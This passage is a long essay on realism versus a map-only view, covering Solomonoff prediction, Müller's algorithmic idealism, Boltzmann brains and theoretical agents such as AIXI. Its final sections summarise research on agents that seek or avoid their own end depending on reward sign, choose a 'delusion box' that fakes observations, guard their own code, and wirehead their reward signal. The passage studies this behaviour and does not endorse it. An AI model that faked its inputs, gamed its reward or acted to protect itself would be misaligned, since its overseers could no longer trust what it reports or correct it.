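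Another commenter imagined two people so far apart that they will never meet. One has the letters "Hlo elt!" and the other has "el,raiy". Alternating between the two sets spells "Hello, reality!", but neither person can ever find this out. The commenter considered the combined message an objective fact.

Worley pointed out that the grid example works only because we are outside it, which does limit what it can prove. A is right because the commenter stipulated a grid with definite cells. The dialogue therefore shows that a creature in her position could be right, but not that we are in that position.

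The rules of the game allow a harder case for the bookkeeping reply. Under the rules in Gardner (1970), an occupied cell with fewer than two occupied neighbours becomes empty at the next step, and an empty cell becomes occupied only if exactly three of its neighbours are. Suppose a single cell is occupied at the first step, in an empty corner far from everything else. At the second step it is empty, and the grid is the same as if the corner had always been empty, so no later state of any cell depends on it.

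The simplest model of this grid leaves out the lone cell, whereas the simplest model of the lost photon includes the photon. On a grid a million cells wide, specifying the cell's position would take about 40 bits, and those bits would never improve a forecast. A creature that adopts the simplest model of its observations will therefore wrongly believe that the corner was empty at the start. A map-only thinker can reply, as in Sally's case, that we are only comparing the creature's model with our own, in which we placed the cell.

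## An observer with no world behind the observations

Most strings of bits have no pattern. Shortening a 1,000-bit string by at least 21 bits requires a program of at most 979 bits that prints it. There are fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ such programs but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened this much. People's observations can be shortened far more. For example, a few pages of formulas can replace centuries of records of sunrises and eclipses.

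In the 2019 discussion of shminux's view, a commenter argued for an external reality from the regularity of our observations. Nearly all the sequences of observations a person might have had are patternless, so a regular one would be hugely improbable unless something made it regular, as a lawful world would. The only other explanation the commenter could think of was coincidence. But if the regularity so far had been luck, our observations should soon become patternless, and they don't.

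### Replies from shminux

Shminux answered that the regularity is an empirical fact, an observation about observations. That is correct, but an observation can still be evidence. Suppose somebody starts with odds of a million to one that a sequence of bits comes from coin tosses rather than from a rule that 0s and 1s alternate. Twenty alternating bits bring the odds to about even, and twenty more make the rule a million-to-one favourite. Shminux can accept this, because it only means keeping the model that predicts better. She still has no reason from the bits to think that the rule governs a world rather than just her observations.

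Shminux also called the commenter's explanation a tautology, since "they come from a predictable universe" only repeats that the observations are predictable. That criticism applies to the phrase alone, but not to a detailed hypothesis about how the Moon moves that lets us forecast eclipses. However, the forecasts come from the details, and shminux can include those in a model.

Another reply was that no agent could exist without some regularity, since even breathing requires a body that can anticipate that breathing will keep it alive. The commenter responded by imagining a learning program whose input comes from a quantum random-number generator. The program exists, but its past input doesn't help it predict the next bit. Shminux objected that someone outside this unpredictable world had to write the program, but admitted not having seriously considered such a case.

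The program also needs orderly hardware, but that order never appears in its input, so shminux can't appeal to it without going beyond the program's observations. The example is also a problem for the commenter, because a random-number generator is an external source. A world behind the observations makes them regular only if that world is lawful, so their regularity is evidence of lawfulness rather than of a world.

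The need to exist doesn't fully explain why an agent's observations are so regular. Agents could probably survive many small irregularities that nobody has ever seen. The commenter asked, for example, why the laws of physics don't change every Sunday. Surviving until today also doesn't explain tomorrow's regularity, because nearly all the strings that begin with a person's first fifty orderly years are patternless from then on.

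The commenter's counting argument, however, relies on an unstated assumption that every string has the same weight. Patternless strings are a huge majority, but that makes regularity improbable only under this assumption. Someone who weights all strings equally can't learn anything, like the person who was certain that a coin was fair. The universal prior gives much more weight to orderly strings, so someone who starts with it will find order less surprising. As the commenter accepted, she can use this prior without mentioning an external reality. A realist can still ask why it suits our observations so well.

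### The success of science

Philosophers of science have a similar argument for realism. In 1975 Hilary Putnam argued that realism is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. If electrons exist and behave roughly as physicists believe, it isn't surprising that their predictions come true. The physicist Markus Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, counts this among the good reasons to be a realist, although his own theory doesn't assume an external world.

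Colin Howson and others objected that this no-miracles argument ignores base rates. Suppose that 10 of 1,010 theories are true, that all the true ones predict well, and that 5 per cent of the false ones do too. Then 60 theories predict well, but only 10 of them are true. Predicting well raises a theory's probability of being true from about 1 per cent to about 17 per cent, so the theory is still probably false. To reach a stronger conclusion, the realist needs an independent estimate of what share of theories are true.

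The argument from regularity has the same gap. We would expect orderly observations if a lawful world produced them, but also if they followed the same laws with no world behind them. Regularity is strong evidence that our observations aren't noise, but it doesn't favour either of these hypotheses over the other. Realists usually think laws without a world are absurdly improbable from the start. They may suspect that the only way to get such laws is to take a theory of the world and keep only what it implies about observations, as Craig's method does with theories of electrons. Müller proposes a law for observations that doesn't start from a theory of the world.

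### A law for what comes next

*Law without law* (Müller, 2017) starts from the question "What will I see next?" Physicists can often answer it. For example, they know that a photon sent at a half-silvered mirror has a 50 per cent chance of going through. Müller's *Algorithmic idealism* describes a harder case, in which a dying patient in 2048 has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him on a computer. The patient asks whether he will really wake up in the simulation. His doctor, a former physicist, laughs and says that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later, and that there is nothing else to know. Asking the simulated man won't help, because he will say that he woke up even if the patient died and a copy with false memories took his place.

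Müller thinks the patient's question has an answer. His theory begins with observer states, which he later calls self states. An observer state contains all the information in an observer at one moment, including information she isn't aware of. It includes her memories, but no information about the craters on the far side of the Moon unless she has seen a picture of them. He encodes each state as a finite string of bits, and his results would be the same if he swapped all the 0s and 1s. Most of these states don't resemble the state of any human or animal.

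The theory's only law is that an observer in state x will next be in state x0 or state x1, with chances equal to the probabilities Solomonoff's predictor assigns them given x, rescaled to add up to 1. Müller means these chances to be objective rather than anyone's beliefs. For example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it is too simple to expect anything. The theory doesn't assume space or matter. It also doesn't assume a computer that runs the programs, because the machine is only part of the definition of the probabilities.

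Each new state contains the whole of the previous one, so no observer ever forgets anything. Müller calls his postulates "deficient" for this reason, and has not yet found a version that allows forgetting. He deals with the choice of universal machine by counting a result as a prediction only if it holds for every machine. But for any particular state, a suitable choice of machine can give the next bit almost any probability, so the patient can't get a definite probability from the theory. Müller compares this with quantum theory, in which physicists gave up predicting outcomes with certainty but kept exact probabilities. In his theory they would give up exact probabilities as well.

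### How the law leads to a world

Müller first proves that regularities tend to last. He considers any property that a computer can check and that an observer's state can always keep, such as consisting of at least 90 per cent 1s. If every state so far has had the property, the chance that the next one will lack it tends to zero as the number of states grows.

This result is weak because "the last bit is 1" and "the last bit is 1 until step N and 0 after that" fit the same record up to step N, a kind of puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman made famous. Müller answers that his law favours the simpler regularity, which becomes established much sooner. The same reasoning applies to the commenter's question about why the laws of physics don't change every Sunday. A program for a world with an unrelated new law each week would be longer, because it would need to specify every law.

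His main theorem concerns any computable probability distribution μ:

chance that the observer's probabilities converge to μ's ≥ 2^(−K(μ)).

The proof starts from the convergence theorem, which implies that M's forecasts approach μ's with probability 1 under μ. The dominance inequality then implies that they do so with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)) under Müller's law. The data come from μ in the convergence theorem, but here they come from Müller's law, and μ is a description that may come to fit them.

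Suppose this happens to an observer called Alice. Then there is a short program that, given random bits, prints strings with the same probabilities as her future observations. She can't calculate these probabilities directly from the law, because they are uncomputable, but she may be able to model the program's computation and predict from that. Müller says she will call this computation the external world. She will find that it follows simple laws with some randomness, and if she works backwards, she will find a simple beginning like the Big Bang. The world will also seem real to her, because its state is connected with what she will experience, such as pain when she hits her head on a brick.

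Müller's theorem doesn't establish his claim that observers will see a world like this "with high probability". If μ takes 10 bits to specify, the theorem guarantees a chance of at least 1 in 1,024. If μ takes 16,000 bits, which was Hutter's guess for the known laws of physics, the guaranteed chance has about 4,800 zeros after the decimal point. These are lower limits, and the chances for all the distributions may add up to a large total. But Müller says he doesn't know whether an observer is certain to converge to some computable distribution, though he suspects that a weaker version of the result always holds.

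A fair coin is also a very simple computable distribution. In the earlier toy case, a four-bit instruction made the machine copy its random input to its output. An observer on that machine has at least a 1/16 chance of receiving only coin tosses forever, like the program attached to the random-number generator. Müller could answer that no such observer is a person, and that someone with fifty years of orderly memories needn't worry about it. Shminux gave a similar answer about agents, but it works better for Müller because his law makes an orderly future likely after an orderly past. His answer still doesn't explain why we have orderly memories.

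Alice's world isn't unique either, because different computations can give the same probabilities, as with the lost photon. Müller compares her choice between them to a physicist's choice of coordinates.

### When two observers share a world

Realists assume that people in the same place see the same sunrise, but Müller has to prove it. In his example, Alice is a guinea pig who finds another guinea pig, Bob, in her world. She could in principle follow the information in Bob's brain and use the laws of her world to predict how it will change. Suppose she works out that Bob will almost certainly see the sun rise tomorrow. Under Müller's law, an observer in Bob's state has his own chance of seeing it, which depends only on that state and might be quite different from the probability Alice calculated.

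Müller proves that the two sets of probabilities converge if Bob's state in Alice's world keeps growing forever and Bob never forgets anything. Müller applies the convergence theorem again, this time treating Alice's probabilities for Bob as the true source. Convergence is certain only according to those probabilities, so the guarantee holds from Alice's point of view.

Even then, the two sets of probabilities may differ greatly while Bob's state is still simple. Müller calls Bob a probabilistic zombie in that case. Suppose it takes 20,000 bits to specify the laws of Alice's world and Bob's place in it, but only 500 bits to describe Bob's state. A program of little more than 500 bits could print that state and then continue in a completely different way. Such programs would have far more weight than Alice's world in the probabilities of what Bob experiences next. Alice would see Bob watch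 the sunrise, but an observer in Bob's state would probably experience something else. The Bob she sees would still have a point of view, though he would be a very unlikely continuation of the earlier Bob. Müller hasn't proved exactly when this happens, but he argues that the people we meet are complex enough to avoid it.

Death also violates the proof's assumptions. Müller imagines a meteorite with a 99 per cent chance of killing Bob in Alice's world. Under the law, every observer has a next state, so an observer in Bob's state must go on to experience something. Müller can't say what, because the impact would presumably destroy memories, and his theory doesn't cover forgetting.

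He draws equally strange conclusions about simulated minds. He argues that nobody dies when someone switches off a simulation, and he thinks that a simulation that takes in no outside information merely displays a computation that exists mathematically anyway, so running it can't harm anyone. But if the programmers start talking to a simulated mind, their world becomes part of the best explanation of its states, and their choices can make it suffer. Krzysztof Sienicki (2024), in *Algorithmic Idealism I*, warns that such ethical conclusions need further premises about consciousness and welfare, which the theory doesn't provide.

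### Boltzmann brains

Shminux remarked in 2019 that a person could also think of herself as a Boltzmann brain hallucinating a reality. A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms through random fluctuations, complete with false memories. In some cosmological models, the universe lasts so long that these brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones.

Suppose one Bob lives on a planet, and 10⁹⁰ fluctuations elsewhere, called Boltzmann brains, match his state exactly. If Bob thinks he is equally likely to be any of them, he should be almost certain that he is a fluctuation and is about to see chaos. But then his memories of learning physics are probably false, and he has lost his reason to believe in the fluctuations. Some cosmologists therefore want to reject any model that contains too many Boltzmann brains.

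On Müller's view, Bob is a state that all of these brains represent, not one of the brains. Asking which brain he is would be like asking whether the number five is the fingers of the left hand or the right. Bob can still ask whether the next hundred bits will resemble ordinary life or chaos, and the answer depends only on his state, however many fluctuations there are.

Müller's law makes chaos improbable because a program that prints an orderly life followed by noise usually has to specify when the noise begins. If Bob's state is a trillion bits long, this typically takes about 40 bits, which reduces the program's weight by a factor of about a trillion. Noise is also hard to compress, but that only makes each particular sequence of noise unlikely. A hundred bits of noise can turn out in about 2¹⁰⁰ different ways, so without the reduction in weight, noise of some kind could still be likely.

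Müller also considers programs that look for Bob's state among the fluctuations. A program that searches the universe more or less at random can be short, but it is extremely unlikely to produce that state. A program that searches for exactly that state would have to contain a complete description of it. Neither has much weight compared with a program that follows Bob on his planet. Müller concludes that cosmologists can't reject a model for containing too many Boltzmann brains. Sienicki calls this a genuine and distinctive proposal, but points out that it depends on accepting the theory.

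### A realist's objections

The philosopher Kelvin McQueen, a realist, has worked with Müller to find out exactly where they disagree. Each argues his own side in their joint paper, *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026). A companion paper, *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), explains the procedure. The critic had to present the strongest version of the theory, under its author's supervision, before raising his objections.

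McQueen asks what the theory's probabilities are probabilities of. "You will be in state y next" seems to describe a self that moves between states. If selves exist in addition to the states, there must be a definite number of them, but Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains relied on there being no way to count observers. Such selves would also raise a problem if surgeons separated the two halves of a patient's brain and each half lived on in a different body. The patient would have about a 50 per cent chance of continuing as either, but if a self moved into one body, the other would seem to have no self.

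Selves might instead be bundles of connected states, as the philosopher Derek Parfit thought. But McQueen argues that Parfit's bundles need continuity in space and time, and Müller's states aren't in space or time. Psychological continuity doesn't pick out one sequence of states either. A woman reading this sentence has possible next states in which she reads on, rereads it, or gives up. If only the most probable sequence counted as her, nothing improbable could happen to her.

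Müller replies that his theory has no selves and doesn't need them. He treats "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question, and points out that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. Suppose someone duplicates Alice, then duplicates both copies, and continues until 2ⁿ people remember having been her. Müller holds that all of them are conscious and that no outside observer could find a fact about which one she became. The theory's probabilities concern what Alice should expect before the duplication starts. Some copies will have very atypical experiences and may reject the theory, just as a lottery winner may refuse to believe that winning was unlikely.

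Müller acknowledges a limit to the comparison with quantum theory. Physicists can repeat a quantum experiment thousands of times and compare the frequencies with the probabilities. Repeating Alice's duplication wouldn't provide such a test, because it produces every copy each time. He agrees that he needs to explain more clearly what his probabilities mean.

McQueen also doubts that the theory solves the problem of Boltzmann brains. An observer's state includes information that she isn't aware of, as the insect's state includes signs of the table's edge. A Boltzmann brain's state may likewise include signs of the chaos around it, for instance in its outer layers. Its disintegration would then be a predictable next step rather than an unlikely one.

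Müller answers that the great majority of Boltzmann brains are random fluctuations in random surroundings, so their states contain almost no information about what is outside them. This is a good reply to cosmologists who argue from the number of brains. But it also relies on what most brains are like, whereas in Müller's theory only an observer's own state determines what she should expect. A person can't examine the unconscious part of her state to check that it contains no signs of chaos. Müller accepts that people can't fully know their own states, and that more work is needed on how they should make predictions without this knowledge.

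### A law in place of a world

In August 2026 Sienicki revised his 2024 assessment of the theory because he thought he had presented proposals as established results. He now stresses that Müller's strongest theorems apply only to observers who never forget, and that nobody has extended them to more realistic observers. He thinks the theory would fail in its main aims if no version with forgetting led to an external world, or if it couldn't reproduce the statistics of ordinary quantum experiments.

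The theory's more unusual predictions are harder to test, because often only the person who undergoes the experiment can learn the result. Müller hopes that success in ordinary physics will give people a reason to trust the theory in cases like the patient's. But he also expects the theory to agree with standard physics in ordinary cases, so its success there would support a realist's account equally well.

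The theory supports part of the map-only view. Müller doesn't assume an external world, yet he can explain why an observer might predict best by modelling one. For Alice, the world is a useful model, as shminux said. But Müller's law isn't a model in shminux's sense, because the insect's chance of falling doesn't depend on anyone's predictions. If the patient is confident of waking up in the simulation but his chance is tiny, he is mistaken, even if nobody else can find out. Müller's observer states and their chances are therefore a territory.

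Müller can't explain why the law of observer states favours compressible futures, just as the realist can't explain why the world is lawful. He argues that algorithmic probability is a natural choice because it relies only on the idea of computation, and because Solomonoff's method would succeed in ordinary physics. But a law that gave 0 and 1 equal chances at every step would be even simpler, and observers under that law would almost certainly see only noise. The best reason to prefer Müller's law to that one is that our observations are orderly, which is also the realist's reason for believing in a lawful world.

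## A predictor whose camera or memory is about to fail

Müller's law gives every observer a next state, but a real predictor may run out of observations. Suppose a program forecasts each frame from a rooftop camera. The camera's bracket has rusted, and within the hour the camera will fall and break. If the broken camera keeps sending black frames, the program's forecasts of blue sky will score badly, and it will soon start forecasting black. If the camera sends nothing, the record stops. The program's last forecast, 99 per cent for blue sky, is never compared with an outcome, so it never counts as a prediction error.

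Memory can fail too. Suppose a faulty chip changes the stored forecast from 99 per cent to 5 per cent before the next frame arrives. The program then calculates the wrong penalty, even though its observation is correct. A backup copy of the forecast could reveal the change, but without one the program has nothing to check the stored number against.

### Whether a string can represent its own end

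A predictor that has received 0101 can't tell by waiting whether its camera has broken or the next bit is late, because it holds the same string in both cases.

Solomonoff's predictor can still give the end some probability, such as the 4/22 missing from its forecasts after 0101 in the toy case. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets such missing probability as an agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where dying means receiving no more observations and taking no more actions.

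They also describe an equivalent version in which a special symbol, say #, follows the last observation and repeats forever. In the toy case, # gets the missing 4/22, so the forecasts add up to 1. Strings can therefore represent a broken camera, but # stands for the lack of an observation, so the predictor never receives it. An engineer who finds the camera on the pavement could write # in the record and calculate the predictor's loss as log₂(22/4), or about 2.5 bits, but that calculation relies on the engineer's observation because the predictor has none.

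The longer a predictor keeps receiving observations, the less it expects them to stop. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to two hypotheses that are identical except that the camera has a 1 per cent risk of breaking before each frame under one and no risk under the other. Each frame that arrives multiplies the odds on the risky hypothesis by 0.99. After 100 frames, the predictor puts the risk at about 0.27 per cent, and after 1,000 it is almost certain that the camera can't break. But if the true risk is 1 per cent, it stays at 1 per cent however many frames have arrived. Martin and colleagues prove a general version, in which the estimated risk tends to zero as long as observations continue.

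Some of this confidence is reasonable, because a camera that has lasted 1,000 frames probably is sturdy. But only the end of the predictor's string would favour the risky hypothesis, and the predictor can't learn from that. People learn about death from other people's deaths, and a predictor might see another camera fall off the roof, but it would need a hypothesis that connects that fall with the end of its own string.

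### AIXI and the boundary around it

The end matters more to a predictor that can act. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, works in cycles. It sends out an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI predicts percepts with a mixture like Solomonoff's, except that each hypothesis gives probabilities for percepts that depend on the agent's actions so far. It then follows the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest value:

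V = Σ γₜ × rₜ × P(h).

The sum runs over every time t and every possible history h up to that time. P(h) is the history's probability under the policy and the mixture, rₜ is the reward at time t, and γₜ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

AIXI and its environment exchange only actions and percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen, presses buttons and doesn't think the game is simulating her. AIXI likewise assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy.

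*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two buttons. Button 1 gives a reward of 1. Button 2 gives 2, but each press has an even chance of ending everything before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its size, the second for a quarter, and so on. Always pressing 1 is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Always pressing 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3, because the chance of surviving also halves with each press.

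If we subtract 3 from both rewards, always pressing 1 is worth −2 and always pressing 2 is worth −1/3, so the dangerous button becomes the better choice. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change decisions, but it does here because the formula adds nothing after the end, which amounts to a reward of zero forever. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are always negative.

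### Missing probability as ignorance

In their paper on value, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match an agent's chance of dying. No algorithm can separate the programs that stop printing from the ones that continue, so M includes both. The missing probability may therefore mean only that some hypotheses have stopped making forecasts.

They suggest treating the gap as ignorance. In the toy case, the probability of a 0 could then be anything from 17/22 to 21/22, and the probability of a 1 anything from 1/22 to 5/22. The woman who sold bets on both symbols for a total of 82p could have avoided her sure loss by pricing each bet at the top of its range, for a total of about £1.18.

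An agent needs a rule for acting on a range of probabilities, and the one they study assumes the worst. In the button example, the worst that can follow a gap is the lower reward at every remaining step, and this changes the values:

| Reading of the missing probability | Rewards for buttons 1 and 2 | Always press 1 | Always press 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The end | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
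| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 |

An agent that treats the gap as ignorance prefers button 2 with either set of rewards, so subtracting 3 no longer affects its choice. But if button 2 really can kill it, this agent chooses wrongly when the rewards are 1 and 2. The two readings agree whenever the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation then gives the same reward as ending. Wyeth and Hutter add that treating the gap as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

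M assigns the same numbers on either reading. Neither M's definition nor the observations determine what the gap means, so whoever uses M has to decide.

### The anvil

Rob Bensinger, writing on LessWrong, argued that AIXI's boundary would make it dangerous to itself if someone could build it. He imagines AIXI running on impossibly powerful hardware, getting rewards for scientific work, and dropping an anvil on its own head to see what happens. He calls such agents Cartesian, after Descartes' separation of mind and body, because they can't hypothesize that their own computation is a physical process that an anvil could stop. AIXI might learn a great deal about the computer under the anvil, but it couldn't recognize that computer's workings as its own reasoning. No program can compute what AIXI does, so none of its hypotheses contains a complete AIXI.

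Bensinger considers adding programs that halt, but thinks this wouldn't help. A program that halts when the anvil lands needs extra bits to encode that condition. The agent has no evidence favouring those bits, because its observations have never stopped before. He makes a similar argument about programs whose output goes blank.

He also says that a standard Solomonoff predictor's hypotheses don't include strings that end. This is wrong for M, as its missing probability shows. His argument about weights is stronger, and the theorem that survival lowers the estimated risk supports it. But that theorem covers only the actions the agent takes. If AIXI initially believes that jumping off a cliff would kill it, and so never jumps, surviving other actions gives it no reason to change that belief.

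An anonymous specialist on AIXI replied that the agent can represent such damage. Suppose that from step 718 on, the command to stretch out the left arm moves the right arm instead. AIXI will believe it gave the usual command and will see the wrong arm move. This is another computable environment, so AIXI already has a hypothesis for it. The same applies to any computable change to the sensors, such as a camera that starts sending only black frames. The specialist saw no real difference between receiving no observations and receiving "black" forever with a fixed reward. The specialist added that any learner, human or not, might drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is harmful.

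This reply shows that AIXI can represent a broken camera, but not that it will predict the break before it happens. Two programs might both model the anvil and the computer beneath it. After the anvil lands, one prints black frames, while the other keeps printing the view from where the camera used to be. Both fit every observation so far, so their relative weight depends on their lengths, as with the programs that differed about the lost photon.

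Minor damage could help the agent choose between them. If covering the lens has darkened the picture and loosening a cable has scrambled it, a program with one general rule connecting hardware to frames may be shorter than a program that lists exceptions. Bensinger wants agents to have such hypotheses from the start. He calls them bridge hypotheses because they link an agent's physical state to what it perceives, and he presents formalising them as an unsolved problem.

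Memory damage is harder to fit into the specialist's reply. AIXI plans as if it will always choose its actions from its true history. If the anvil corrupts its memory and this changes its actions in a computable way, AIXI can model this as an environment that garbles its commands. It may then predict its percepts correctly while attributing a memory fault to the arm. A realist would call that hypothesis false, but shminux would not object as long as the forecasts were good. The reply doesn't cover an AIXI that reasons perfectly from a false memory, because no program can compute what it would do. The specialist accepts that AIXI can't understand uncomputable changes, but says that computable agents can't either.

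### Agents that predict their own actions

A simple way to remove the boundary is to treat actions and percepts as a single string and have M predict all of it. In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter use the name "joint AIXI" for an agent that does this, and they test it on an environment that repeats each action back as the percept. A person would notice the pattern within a few steps. AIXI learns it too, because the rule is a short program that keeps its weight whatever the actions are.

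Joint AIXI can fail to learn it. For some sequences of actions, the probability Joint AIXI gives to all the percepts so far falls towards zero, so its total penalty grows without limit. Because actions are now part of the string, a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting the actions well even if it predicts the percepts badly. M could copy the doubled digits of Chaitin's constant, but there are other doubled strings on which M provably never becomes reliable.

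An adversary has to choose these actions, and no program can generate them. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that it would fail in practice. They also prove that rescaling M's forecasts to add up to 1 solves the problem for every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps sending percepts. Whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open question. But rescaling removes the missing probability, so the agent can no longer use it to represent its own death. The theorems are about learning, and none covers an agent whose hardware breaks.

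Realizability also fails for AIXI, because its own behaviour is harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses. One remedy is to give the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. An agent that uses the oracle can then have hypotheses that include agents like itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this remedy. Each of its agent's hypotheses is a "universe", which describes how the agent behaves and learns as well as everything around it. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions of its own actions and percepts converge to the right ones.

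This changes what the agent can infer from its own choices. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will defect. The agent that Meulemans and colleagues describe can take its own decision to cooperate as evidence that its copy will cooperate too. They show that an agent with a Solomonoff prior expects its surroundings to resemble it somewhat, because universes containing similar agents have shorter descriptions.

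Such an agent could have a hypothesis in which its own actions go wrong after the anvil lands, so it wouldn't have to attribute the errors to the arm. This answers part of Bensinger's objection. But the agent still learns only from actions and percepts, and if both stop, it can't find out that it gave the wrong universe too much weight. A realist may add that the convergence theorem assumes a true universe. The agent itself uses only a mixture of universes, so a map-only thinker can reply that the agent has just added itself to its map.

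### A repaired camera or a pleasing picture

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives agents like AIXI access to a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. An agent that values only reward will use the box to show itself the maximum reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) takes a bound from this argument. If the maximum reward is 1 and the agent averages 0.6 without the box, the bound implies that the agent will choose the box once it is more than about 71 per cent sure that the box exists.

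An agent that values correct predictions will also use the box, because it can choose a picture that never changes and then predict every frame. The weather forecaster could do the same by filling in her own outcome column. So an agent whose only goal is low prediction error can't be relied on to keep its camera working. Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent and found that only the knowledge-seeking one behaved entirely as expected. It values observations it thought improbable, and the box provides few of those because it shows the agent what it has already chosen.

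They also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Under reasonable conditions, the agent that values reward then behaves exactly like one whose only task is to keep its code intact. It will protect its memory, but it has no reason to care whether its camera is accurate.

Hibbard proposed that agents should value things in their models instead of their observations. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight while he writes. He believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and their happiness matters to him although he can't see or hear them. His agent first infers a model q from its history h, then calculates

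u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z),

where z runs over the possible histories of the model's hidden states, such as where the dogs are and how they feel.

Suppose the kitchen camera is failing, and the agent can either repair it or put a photograph of contented dogs in front of it. The agent is sure to see contented dogs with the photograph and has a 90 per cent chance of seeing them with a repaired camera, so if it values only what it sees, it will choose the photograph. But in its model, the dogs may have a 95 per cent chance of being well if the agent can notice an empty water bowl, and only 80 per cent if it can't. If it values the dogs in the model, it will repair the camera.

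Hibbard supports the proposal with examples rather than a general proof. The designers have to describe what the agent should value before it has learned its model, and their description may not match anything in that model. The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

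Defining an agent's values over its model of the world doesn't rule out delusion either, because the model also contains the camera and its picture. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent whose utility depends on the state of the world but is highest when the agent has fixed its own reward signal at the maximum. Hibbard objected that his own utility functions are different in spirit from this one.

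To choose the repair, the agent only needs a model that represents the dogs and the picture separately. It doesn't need to believe in an external world, and launching the colony ship didn't require that belief either.

But the agent also has to judge its plans by its current model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a model-based utility has to depend on the agent's whole history, because the model does. If the agent forgets that it put up the photograph, a year of seeing contented dogs may give it a model in which the dogs are certainly well. Under that later model, the photograph was the better plan, even though the agent can predict with its current model that the photograph will mislead it and that the repair is better.

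A realist can justify using the present model by saying that she wants the dogs to be well, not just to believe that they are. A map-only thinker can follow the same rule, but she can't defend it by saying that the present model fits more observations, because the later one will fit an extra year of them. Her best defence is that her present map already includes the photograph in front of the lens and the gap in her memory that would make the later map wrong.
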